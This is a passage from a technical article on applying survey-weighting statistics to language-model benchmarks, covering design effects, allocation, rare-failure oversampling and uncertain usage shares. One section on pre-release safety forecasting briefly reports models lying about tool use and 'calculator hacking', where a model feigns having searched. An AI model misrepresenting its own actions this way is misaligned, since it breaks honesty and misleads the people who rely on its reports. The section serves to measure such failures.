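Suppose that the results on $n$ items are independent and all have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. The plain average then has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. In the weighted average, item $i$ counts for $w_i/\sum w_i$, so the variance is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives

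$$\text{deff} = \frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} = 1 + CV^2(w),$$

where $CV(w)$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. *weightflow* (2026), a software package for survey weighting, gives both forms. For the publisher, the calculation is:

1. The squared weights add up to 500 × 0.4² + 300 × 0.333² + 200 × 3.5² = 80 + 33 + 2,450 = 2,563.
2. The weights themselves add up to 1,000.
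3. The design effect is 1,000 × 2,563/1,000² = 2.56.
4. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect, 1,000/2.56, or about 390.

Almost all of the loss comes from the writing items, which contribute 2,450 of the 2,563.

The formula doesn't use grades, so it gives the same answer for every model, and the publisher can apply it before running any of them. But it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the results. *balance* (2023), another weighting package, notes that statisticians call such weights "haphazard". The publisher's weights aren't haphazard, because both they and the models' results depend on the task.

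### Calculating the variance directly

Once the grades are in, the publisher can calculate the variance of a weighted score without that assumption. If a model succeeds on a share $p_g$ of the $n_g$ items in group $g$, the variance is approximately

$$\sum_g P_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}.$$

For model A, the variance is 0.2² × 0.09/500 + 0.1² × 0.16/300 + 0.7² × 0.24/200 = 0.00060. The standard error is its square root, 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

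| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the plain average | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error of the weighted score | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Increase in variance | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |
| Increase according to Kish's formula | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |

Right-or-wrong results vary most when a model succeeds about half the time. Model A gets 60% of writing items and 90% of coding items right, so its results vary most on the writing items, which have the large weights. Kish's formula therefore understates how much precision model A's score loses. Model B's results vary least on writing items, where it gets 80% right, so the formula overstates the loss for model B.

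If the weighted scores are correct, the publisher would get the same precision from a random sample of about 360 of its own requests for model A and about 430 for model B. Kish's effective sample size of 390 is a decent approximation for both.

Model B's weighted lead is 9 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results in each group, since both attempted the same items. If they had attempted different items, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Pairing the results therefore improves precision about as much as doubling the number of items would, and makes up for much of the precision lost to weighting. The lead is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard error doesn't show whether the benchmark's writing items are harder than the publisher's requests.

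### When weighting makes an estimate more precise

Weighting can also reduce variance, as in Little and Vartivarian's simulations. Suppose the publisher draws 1,000 of its requests at random and grades model A on them, and the model's success rate on each task is the same as in the benchmark. The draw might contain 230 coding, 90 maths and 680 writing requests, slightly different from the true mix. Post-stratification restores the true mix, which removes the part of the variance due to differences between groups. With an overall success rate of $\bar{p}$, the total splits into

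$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \sum_g P_g\,p_g(1-p_g) + \sum_g P_g\,(p_g - \bar{p})^2.$$

For model A, the variance of 0.218 is the sum of 0.202 within groups and 0.016 between groups. Post-stratification removes the between-group part, which cuts the variance by about 7%, as much as grading 77 more requests would. The reduction is larger when the groups' success rates differ more. If a model succeeded on 95% of one half of the requests and 35% of the other half, post-stratification would cut the variance by 40%.

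Kish's formula can't measure this gain. For the draw above, it gives a design effect of 1.006, which implies a slight loss of precision. A small sample may actually lose precision, because its weights vary more by chance.

The publisher's benchmark gets little of this benefit because its design sets the share of writing at 20% instead of 70%. Correcting a difference that large reduces precision far more than removing the variation between groups increases it.

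### Trimming the largest weights

Survey statisticians often trim weights, which means capping the largest ones. If the publisher caps the writing weight at 2, the design effect falls to 1.86 and the effective sample size rises from 390 to about 536.

However, the weights now add up to 200 for coding, 100 for maths and 400 for writing, so writing makes up 400/700, or 57%, of the score instead of 70%. Model A scores 71.4% and model B 75.7%, so model B's lead shrinks from 9 points to about 4. The standard error of the lead falls only from 2.3 points to 1.9. The publisher would be accepting an error of almost 5 points in the lead to reduce its standard error by less than half a point.

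Trimming makes more sense when a large weight belongs to a single item. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items has only one item for a type of request that makes up 5% of real use. The item's weight is 50. If a model would succeed on half of such requests, that one result adds 2.5 points to the standard error. Capping the weight at 10 reduces this to about 0.5 points. It also reduces that type's share of the score to about 1%, so if the model does 20 points worse on it than on everything else, the score will be about 0.8 points too high, which is less than the 2-point reduction in standard error.

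Large survey weights often belong to a few unusual respondents, as in this second case. In a benchmark weighted by task, they belong to a whole group of items, and capping them changes the population that the score describes. The choice of cap gives an evaluator another way to choose the winner. The publisher's two models tie with a cap of 1.25, and model A leads with any lower cap. An evaluator who caps weights should choose the cap before seeing the scores and publish the uncapped result as well.

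### Items that share a source

All the calculations so far treat the items as independent. Benchmarks often include several questions about one document, or one question translated into many languages, and a model that misreads the document may get every question about it wrong. The survey equivalent is interviewing several people in the same household.

If each source has $m$ items, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of

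$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose the 200 writing items ask for five pieces of writing about each of 40 source texts, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The factor is 1.8, so the 200 items give as much precision as about 111 independent items. The standard error of model A's weighted score rises from 2.5 points to 3.3. If $\rho$ were 1, the 200 items would give only as much precision as 40 independent items.

To get a valid standard error, the publisher can average the results for each text and calculate the variance from the differences between those averages. To compare two models, it should do the same with the difference between their results on each item. These differences may be less alike within a text than either model's results are.

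Clustering also affects which new items are worth writing. Adding 200 items, five on each of the 40 existing texts, would raise the effective number of items from 111 to 143. Adding 200 items on 40 new texts would raise it to 222. In logs of real use, a heavy user who keeps sending the same template has the same effect as a text with many questions.

### How many items to draw from each group

The publisher can also replace or extend the benchmark with requests from its own records. If it can grade 1,000 of them, the simplest plan is to sample each group in proportion to its share of real use. Every item then has the same weight, and the design effect is 1.

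Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest possible variance for a single score. Adding one item to group $g$ reduces the variance by about $P_g^2\sigma_g^2/n_g^2$, where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the results in that group. An allocation is best when one more item would help equally in every group, which happens when

$$n_g = n\,\frac{P_g\,\sigma_g}{\sum_h P_h\,\sigma_h}.$$

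Groups therefore get more items if they are common in real use or if the model's results on them vary a lot.

| 1,000 items | Coding | Maths | Writing | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | Standard error, lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark as it is | 500 | 300 | 200 | 2.45 | 2.04 | 2.28 |
| In proportion to real use | 200 | 100 | 700 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Neyman allocation for A | 136 | 90 | 774 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
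| Neyman allocation for B | 219 | 110 | 671 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.40 |

Sampling items in the publisher's mix instead of the benchmark's cuts the standard errors by more than a third. Neyman allocation reduces them almost no further, and the best allocation for one model is slightly worse than proportional sampling for the other. The gain is usually small for right-or-wrong grades because their standard deviation changes slowly with the success rate, from 0.5 at 50% to 0.3 at 90%. Neyman allocation matters more when a model almost always succeeds on one group, or when grading costs differ. If costs differ, the publisher would divide each group's $P_g\sigma_g$ by the square root of the cost per item. For example, if writing items cost four times as much to grade as the others, their share of the items under model A's allocation would fall from 77% to 63%.

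The publisher can add items to the benchmark instead of replacing all of it. Adding 500 writing items to the existing 1,000 items would lower model A's standard error to 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 if the 500 new items followed the benchmark's old proportions. If the new writing items turn out to be much easier than the old ones, though, the publisher should use only the new ones for that group.

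Neyman allocation also requires knowing the standard deviations before the items are graded. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested ways of guessing them in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026). They took four datasets that people had already graded in full, hid the grades, and compared rules for choosing which grades to reveal. Their reference method sorts the answers into ten groups by an AI judge's score or another automatic score, and samples each group in proportion to its size.

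Once automatic scores had been used to stratify the sample, also using them to correct the estimate, as prediction-powered methods do, reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests. Unequal allocation across strata sometimes helped more, but it increased the error where the automatic scores were confident and people's grades still varied. Spending part of the budget on a pilot to learn the variances, and moderating the allocation it suggested, beat an allocation based on scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on people's preferences between answers. Even for the question-answering systems, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot's grades influenced which answers people graded next.

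Liu and colleagues also found that scoring individual systems more accurately did not always make the choice of the best system more reliable. Proportional sampling seems the right starting point for most evaluators.

### Sampling live traffic

Drawing requests at random from a product's logs gives every request in those logs a known probability of being selected. The sample then roughly matches the logs in its mix of tasks, languages and lengths, and in characteristics that nobody recorded. Kawano and colleagues point out that companies often choose conversations for human grading because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's interest, so those samples lack this advantage.

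A company can even use random requests to test a model before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.
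4. Treat the share of bad replies as a forecast, and compare it with the rate after release.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But the forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no more accurate overall than assuming they would match the previous model's.

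The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, which neither weighting nor random sampling can fix.

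OpenAI now publishes both kinds of test. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also gives forecasts from uniformly sampled conversations, such as about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The hard conversations can show whether a model has improved on known problems, but they can't be weighted into an estimate for ordinary use because nobody knows how likely each one was to be chosen.

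### Oversampling rare failures

A uniform sample reveals little about very rare events. If none of $n$ independent replies is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no bad replies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, put this limit at roughly 0.003% for 100,000 conversations. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, a company would need about 30 million conversations.

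The remedy is to sample likely failures more often and give them smaller weights. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. A cheap classifier flags 10,000 answers, including 800 of the harmful ones. The company can afford to have people check 2,000 answers:

| Flagged and unflagged answers checked | Harmful answers found, on average | Standard error per 100,000 |
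|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random, about 20 and 1,980 | 2 | 71 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 80 | 45 |
| 323 and 1,677 (Neyman allocation) | 26 | 38 |

The true rate is 100 per 100,000, so the random sample gives very little information about it. The even split finds the largest number of harmful answers, which is useful for studying them. But each flagged answer in that sample represents 10 answers and each unflagged one represents 990, so a single harmful answer among the unflagged ones would add 99 per 100,000 to the estimate. Neyman allocation therefore draws most of the sample from the unflagged answers. How much it helps to oversample flagged answers depends on how many harmful answers the classifier misses.

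The 2,000 answers from the even split give as precise an estimate as 4,900 random ones, because the small weights fall on the answers whose results vary most. Kish's formula is misleading here, since it gives an effective sample size of about 1,020, half the actual number.

Pinterest has used this approach every day for more than a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. The company wants to know what share of views go to posts that break its rules. A post's chance of being drawn is proportional to

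$$C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of times people saw the post that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from an existing safety model. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the estimate divides each post's views by its chance of selection, much as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator does.

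In three policy areas, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and squaring it narrowed the interval by another 15%. But raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because a few posts with tiny scores had very large weights. Making the score less accurate widened the interval but added almost no bias, because the chances of selection were still known.

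Labelling errors do more damage. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged views are false positives. Pinterest checks for this by having people review a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues add that day-to-day changes often come from ambiguous cases and shifting topics, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce those changes.

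If a program can generate test cases, an evaluator can search for the kinds that a model fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for benchmarks on which models now make very few mistakes. It repeatedly shifts the sampling towards cases like those the model has failed, then weights the results to match the original distribution. Some draws still come from that distribution, which limits the weights. If a tenth do, no case can have a weight above 10. This is better than trimming because it prevents large weights without adding bias.

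### Correcting a large volunteer sample with a small random one

Random samples cost much more than opt-in samples, so some survey firms give the same questionnaire to a small random sample and a large opt-in one. The firm uses the random sample to estimate how common certain habits are when there are no official figures for them, such as hours spent online. It then weights the opt-in respondents to match those estimates.

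A software company could do the same with conversations. Suppose customers volunteer 5,000 conversations with its chatbot, and the company also draws 200 at random from its logs. Single-message conversations make up 80% of the volunteered ones but 50% of the random ones. The chatbot succeeds in 85% of single-message conversations and 60% of longer ones. Its success rate across the volunteered conversations is 80%, and weighting them to match the random sample's mix lowers it to 72.5%.

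The 50% comes from only 200 conversations, so it has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The chatbot's success rate differs by 25 points between the two kinds of conversation, so this uncertainty contributes 0.9 points to the standard error of the estimated success rate, which is about 1.2 points in total. Using the 200 random conversations alone would give a standard error of 3.2 points.

Among conversations of the same length, selection must still be unrelated to the grade. The company can check for large differences, but not small ones, by grading the 200 random conversations too. It also needs a new random sample each time it repeats the exercise, because the kinds of people who volunteer can change.

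### Privacy, grading and access

Privacy rules make even a company's own sample incomplete. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. They sampled randomly from the remaining conversations, so their forecasts describe only that part of ChatGPT's use.

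Real requests are harder to grade than benchmark items because they have no answer key. Somebody has to judge whether a letter is tactful or a legal summary is sound. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold, but deciding whether a post breaks a written rule may be easier than judging a long piece of work. Because an AI judge makes errors, people need to check a random sample of its grades. Prediction-powered estimation can then use those checks to correct the result.

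Re-running requests to an agent can also cause harm, since the new model might send a real email or delete a real file. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past responses, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the simulated session was chosen 11.6% of the time.

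The hardest obstacle for outside evaluators is access. In a trial, three outside teams studied how people use Claude. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, but the researchers received only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each. Evaluators can use these counts to set target shares for weighting, but they can't get new items from them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that the system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and that Anthropic plans to raise those minimums substantially. This protects people with unusual requests but hides the rare uses that an evaluator might want to oversample.

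The researchers also couldn't check how Claude had labelled the conversations. Anthropic had them try their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. For example, according to the appendix, if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will report one each time, however minor.

Outsiders can use WildChat's prompts as items too. Williams and colleagues regenerated replies to 100,000 of its conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. That is surprisingly close for such old prompts. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors were far larger for agent-related problems because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Outside evaluators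 still have no public random sample for measuring how well agents do real work.

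## When the make-up of real use is uncertain

Model B's 9-point weighted lead is based on exactly 20% of the publisher's requests being for coding, 10% for maths and 70% for writing. If the publisher counted those shares in a sample of its logs, they are estimates, and they may soon be out of date. An outside evaluator who takes shares from the AI companies' usage reports knows even less, because the reports cover other people's requests.

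### Estimating the target first

Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, split weighting into two tasks. The analyst first estimates the make-up of the population from available sources, then fits weights that make the sample match it. Nearly every textbook skips the first task by treating the control totals (the population shares that the weights have to reproduce) as exact, even though estimating them can be the harder task.

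Their main example is American opinion polls from 1936 to 1952. The pollsters told interviewers how many people of each kind to find but let them choose whom to approach, and the samples contained too few women, Southerners, Black people and poorer people. To correct this, an analyst might want to know how many adults had each combination of region, race and phone ownership, which was a sign of wealth. The 1940 census recorded race and region, and AT&T knew how many homes in each region had a phone, but no source combined all three until the 1960 census.

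An analyst could fill the gap in several ways:

- Rake to the separate shares for region, race and phone ownership, and ignore the combinations.
- Assume that within each region, Black people and others were equally likely to have a phone. In 1940, the South had 25% of the population, 76% of Southerners were not Black, and 84% had no phone. Multiplying these gives 16% of the population for Southerners who were not Black and had no phone. But the assumption is wrong, since in 1960 70% of white Southerners had a phone and only 39% of Black Southerners did.
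- Fit a model that carries the 1960 pattern back in time. It lets the combinations change gradually from year to year while staying close to the totals known for each year. Caughey and colleagues use this method, called dynamic ecological inference.

The choice matters. In a Gallup poll from October 1946, the Democrats' lead over the Republicans in party identification was:

| Target | Democratic lead | Standard error |
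|---|---|---|
| No weighting | −1 | 1.7 |
| Separate shares for 1940 | +10 | 2.0 |
| Modelled combinations for 1946 | +5 | 2.7 |

The two weighted estimates differ in both the year and the use of combinations, so the table doesn't show which difference halved the lead. Caughey and colleagues also calculated how uncertain the modelled shares were. Including that uncertainty barely changed the standard error, but switching from one reasonable target to another moved the lead by 5 points. A standard error for the shares can therefore leave out most of the uncertainty about them.

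For the full set of polls, they estimated the sizes of 27,648 groups in every year, then checked the weighted results against reference figures not used in the weighting. Weighting lowered average car ownership in the polls from 54.6% to 51.9%, closer to the true 49.4%. It lowered the share of people with some college education only from 23.0% to 20.4%, still far above the true 12.4%. The new weights typically reduced errors by about half a point compared with an earlier set based only on 1940 figures. Weighting at all had reduced errors by 1 to 3 points, so most of the gain came from having a roughly correct target.

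The university in the raking example could also borrow from an older source. It knew that 30% of its requests are about coding and 50% are in English, but not how many are both. Raking took the link between coding and English from the benchmark, which gave model A a score of 75.3% when its true success rate was 72.6%. Suppose the university has records from last year, when both characteristics were logged together:

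| | Coding, English | Coding, other | General, English | General, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's requests | 12% | 8% | 48% | 32% |
| Raked to this year's shares | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% |

Post-stratifying the benchmark to the second row gives model A's true score of 72.6%. The university has raked the target instead of the benchmark, which works if the link between task and language hasn't changed since last year.

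When population estimates are imperfect, weighting to broad groups can leave less bias than weighting to narrow ones, as numerical examples in the National Academies' *Using the American Community Survey* (2007) show. An evaluator who has a good estimate of coding's share of use, but only guesses for each programming language, should probably weight on coding as a whole unless the models' results differ a lot between languages.

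### Adding the error in the shares

The usual variance formulas for post-stratification ignore errors in the control totals. Dever and Valliant (2010), in *A comparison of variance estimators for poststratification to estimated control totals*, found that these formulas can seriously understate the variance when the totals come from another survey. According to Caughey and colleagues, this happens when the other survey isn't much larger than the sample.

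The remedy is to add a term for the error in the totals. Let $D_g$ be model B's lead in group $g$, with hats marking estimates. The variance of its weighted lead is then approximately

$$\sum_g P_g^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{D}_g) + \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_g \hat{P}_g D_g\Big).$$

The first term comes from having a limited number of items, and the second from not knowing the shares exactly. Suppose the publisher's figure for writing has a standard error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and its 10% for maths is exact. Any error in the writing share then means an equal and opposite error in the coding share:

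1. Model B leads by 0.20 on writing and trails by 0.20 on coding, so its overall lead changes by 0.40 times any error in the writing share.
2. The uncertain share therefore contributes 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 to the standard error of the lead.
3. The limited number of items contributes about 0.032, if we treat the two models' errors as independent.
4. Together they make $\sqrt{0.032^2 + 0.02^2}$, or about 0.038.

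Model B's lead of 0.09 is now 2.4 standard errors instead of 2.8. Accounting for both models having attempted the same items would lower the sampling error from 0.032 to 0.023 and the total to 0.030, but it would not reduce the 0.02 that comes from uncertainty about the writing share. If that share is too high, model A's score is too low and model B's is too high, so the two errors add up in the comparison.

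The publisher could reduce the 0.02 by labelling more requests, but not by writing more benchmark items. A random sample of about 84 requests would give a standard error of 0.05. A sample of 1,000 would lower the standard error to about 0.014 and its contribution to the lead's error from 2 points to 0.6. A larger sample wouldn't remove systematic labelling mistakes.

Some weighting methods, including raking, have no ready-made formula for uncertain totals, so Caughey and colleagues recommend a simulation. Each of its thousands of runs draws a possible set of shares, weights the sample to them, and then draws a possible result given the sampling error. If the publisher's errors follow a normal distribution, model A would be ahead in about 0.9% of the runs, compared with 0.2% if the shares were exact.

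Survey statisticians also sometimes pull noisy control totals towards the shares in their own sample, giving more influence to whichever is more precise. This makes sense for a probability sample in which everyone responds. It would be a mistake for the publisher, because the benchmark's 20% share of writing reflects its author's choices and contains no information about the publisher's requests.

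### The share at which the order changes

A standard error for the shares may be hard to justify, especially if they come from an old or unrepresentative source. The publisher can instead work out how wrong the shares would have to be to change its choice. If maths stays at 10% and $w$ is the share of writing, model B's lead in percentage points is

$$20w - 20(0.9 - w) - 10 \times 0.1 = 40w - 19.$$

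This is zero when $w$ is 0.475, so model B leads if writing makes up more than 47.5% of requests. The publisher's estimate of 70% is 22.5 percentage points higher, or 4.5 times the standard error assumed above.

The crossing point depends on which other requests take writing's place. Maths requests favour model A by only 10 points, so if they replaced the writing requests, writing could fall to 40% before the models tied. For any share of maths $m$, model B leads when

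$$w > 0.5 - \frac{m}{4}.$$

Model B is therefore ahead whenever at least half of the requests are for writing, except for a tie when writing is exactly half and there are no maths requests. Model A is ahead whenever writing makes up less than a third. Between a third and a half, the result depends on the share of maths. A reader who knows that most of their requests are for writing can choose Model B without knowing the exact shares.

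The 47.5% comes from measured results, so it is uncertain too. If we treat the models' errors as independent, its standard error is about 6 points. A company whose use is 50% writing shouldn't be confident that model B is the better choice.

### Checking a whole set of targets

The publisher may be unwilling to name a single best estimate. Suppose it is sure only that writing makes up 55% to 80% of its requests and maths 5% to 20%, with coding as the rest. This allows infinitely many mixes, but the publisher has to check only the four corners of the set, where writing and maths both take one of their extreme values:

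| Writing | Maths | Coding | Model A | Model B | Model B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 40% | 73% | 75.5% | 2.5 |
| 55% | 20% | 25% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 4 |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 65.5% | 78% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 64% | 78% | 14 |

The corners are enough because every mix in the set is a weighted average of them. If $P^{(1)}, P^{(2)}, \dots$ are the corners, any mix $P$ in the set equals $\sum_m \lambda_m P^{(m)}$, where the $\lambda_m$ are zero or more and add up to one. The lead, $L(P) = \sum_g P_g D_g$, is then the same average of the leads at the corners:

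$$L(P) = \sum_m \lambda_m\,L(P^{(m)}) \;\ge\; \min_m L(P^{(m)}).$$

An average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it or larger than the largest, so the smallest and largest leads are both at corners of the set. Model B's lead is therefore between 2.5 and 14 points throughout the set. An evaluator with three conflicting sources of usage data can use the same argument by treating each source's shares as a corner.

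With more than two models, checking the corners is enough only if the same model wins at all of them. For example, model C might succeed on 78% of every kind of task, while model A beats it on pure coding and model B beats it on pure writing. If models A and B both score 75% on an even mix of the two, model C wins there.

These are measured leads, so to claim with confidence that model B is ahead throughout the set, the publisher has to test its lead at every corner. Each of the four tests can use the same 5% standard as a single test, by a principle from a 1982 paper by Berger that Hait (2026) applies in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*. If the claim is false, there is at least one corner where model B isn't ahead, and the test there has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake. Since the claim requires every test to pass, so does the claim as a whole. The publisher's results fail at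 the first corner, where the lead of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 2.7.

### Worst case or average

Suppose the publisher might win a contract for software manuals, which would change its requests to 50% coding, 20% maths and 30% writing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 68% | 77% |
| With the contract | 79% | 73% |
| Worst case | 68% | 73% |
| Average, if the contract has a 70% chance | 75.7% | 74.2% |

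Model B ranks first under a worst-case rule, but model A ranks first on average. The average is easy to calculate because a model's average score equals its score on the average mix, which here is 41% coding, 17% maths and 42% writing.

The average uses what the publisher knows about its prospects and minimises the expected number of failed requests, but the 70% probability may be little more than a guess. The models tie at a probability of 60%, so the publisher should choose the probability before looking at the scores.

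A worst-case rule needs no probabilities, and anyone who accepts the set of target mixes has to accept the result. But the result depends on the most extreme mixes in the set, which are often the least plausible. If the set includes every possible mix, a model leads on all of them only if it leads in every group, so the evaluator may reach no conclusion. A model's lowest score can also reflect a mix that is hard for every model, so it is better to compare how far each model trails. Model A trails by at most 9 points and model B by at most 6, which again favours model B.

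For a single company that bears the consequences of its own failures, the average seems the better choice if the probabilities are honestly estimated. Readers of a public leaderboard have many different mixes of requests rather than one unknown mix, so an average over all of them might not match any reader's mix. A range of results is more useful there.

### A characteristic missing from the weights

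Even if the publisher's task shares are exactly right, its weighted scores could still be wrong if its requests within a task differ from the benchmark items for that task. Pollsters had this worry after 2020, when American polls had some of their largest errors in 40 years even though many had started weighting on education. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, Hartman and Huang (2024) propose two ways to measure how strong a missing characteristic would have to be to change a result.

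The first is for characteristics known in the sample but not in the population. Suppose 50 of the benchmark's 200 writing items are short. Model A succeeds on 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones, while model B succeeds on 80% of both. The publisher never recorded the length of its requests, but it can try different values for the share of writing requests that are short. If that share is $s$, model B's overall lead is $16 - 28s$ points. The lead is 9 points if a quarter are short, as in the benchmark, and disappears if 57% are. Someone at the publisher can probably say whether a share that high is plausible.

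The second method covers characteristics that nobody recorded at all. Hartman and Huang show that leaving one out biases a weighted average by

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is the variance of the results and $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance of the weights, which are scaled to average one. The evaluator can calculate both, but $R^2$ and $\rho$ are unknown. The term $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that the missing characteristic accounts for, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results and the errors in the weights caused by leaving that characteristic out.

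For the publisher, $y$ is the difference between the two models' results on an item. Its variance is about 0.20, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models within each task, and the variance of the weights is 1.56. A missing characteristic could erase model B's lead with any of these combinations:

| Part of the ideal weights' variation due to the missing characteristic | Correlation needed to erase the lead |
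|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.16 |

Such numbers are hard to judge on their own, so Hartman and Huang compare them with characteristics that the weights do include. In a poll used as an example in *Sensitivity analysis for survey weights*, a guide to software for the method, a missing characteristic as influential as education would cause a bias of about 0.025. The publisher can compare only with task, the one characteristic in its weights. Leaving out task changes the lead by 18 points, so a missing characteristic half as influential could make the models tie. The method can't establish whether such a characteristic exists, but the result isn't safe enough for the publisher to ignore the possibility.

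### Random weights on four benchmarks

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test how much weights matter for real benchmarks. The researchers, all at Microsoft, used three benchmarks of reasoning and common sense (ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA) and one of news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail). They ran 8 to 14 models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, on each benchmark's 1,005 to 1,221 test prompts.

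Researchers in one study grouped prompts on which the models had similar patterns of success and failure. Then they either kept only the most typical prompt from each group, or kept all the prompts and weighted them by how typical they were. Some models moved by as many as 5 places in rankings of at most 14 models.

They also drew 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores changed by up to 10% on the three reasoning benchmarks and 3% on the news summaries. The top two models swapped places in about half of the draws on ANLI, but models almost never swapped places on the news summaries.

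The random weights are a poor guide to changes in real use. When each prompt gets its own random weight, the standard deviation of the weighted score is almost exactly the ordinary standard error. For a model that gets 80% of 1,200 prompts right, that is about 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws would be about 10 points apart. The spread that Ailem and colleagues found is therefore roughly what sampling error alone would produce, and the top two models on ANLI were practically tied.

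Random weights also leave the mix of tasks almost unchanged. A task that makes up 20% of 1,200 prompts would get about 18% to 22% of the weight in 95% of draws, so the publisher's change, from 20% writing to 70%, would practically never come up. The weights based on groups of prompts are more systematic, but they don't come from data on use either. Keeping one prompt per group also leaves fewer prompts, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank.

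The study's findings about which prompts produce similar results may be more useful. The creators of the ANLI benchmark had collected people's explanations of why a model got each prompt wrong. Prompts tended to produce similar results if their explanations were similar, but not if only their wording was. Several explanations were about arithmetic errors, such as failing to add up a tennis player's lost games. Evaluators may therefore do better to group items by the skill they require than by subject, if someone can label real requests the same way.

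### Three targets for MMLU

Hait tested specific targets instead of random weights. He used published results for 15 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, with 100 phrasings of the prompt. One target gave equal weight to every subject, another gave equal weight to every question, and the third gave double weight to 23 scientific and quantitative subjects.

| | Equal subjects | Equal questions | Extra weight on science |
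|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 79.7% | 79.6% | 77.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 69.9% | 68.9% | 67.1% |
| Lead | 9.8 | 10.7 | 10.5 |

The scores changed by about 2 or 3 points, but all 15 models kept the same order. No weighting by subject could have reversed the top two, because the leader scored higher than the second-place model in all 57 subjects, by between 0.3 and 31.6 points.

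Why did the order survive here when it reversed for the publisher? Let $t$ be the part of the total weight that has to move between groups to turn one target into another, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. Moving weight from one group to another can change the lead by at most the difference between the leads in those groups, so

$$\text{change in lead} \;\le\; t \times (\text{largest group lead} - \text{smallest group lead}).$$

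| | Weight moved | Range of group leads | Largest possible change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher: benchmark's mix to its own | 50% | 40 points | 20 points | 18 points |
| MMLU: equal subjects to extra science | 17% | 31 points | 5.4 points | 0.7 points |

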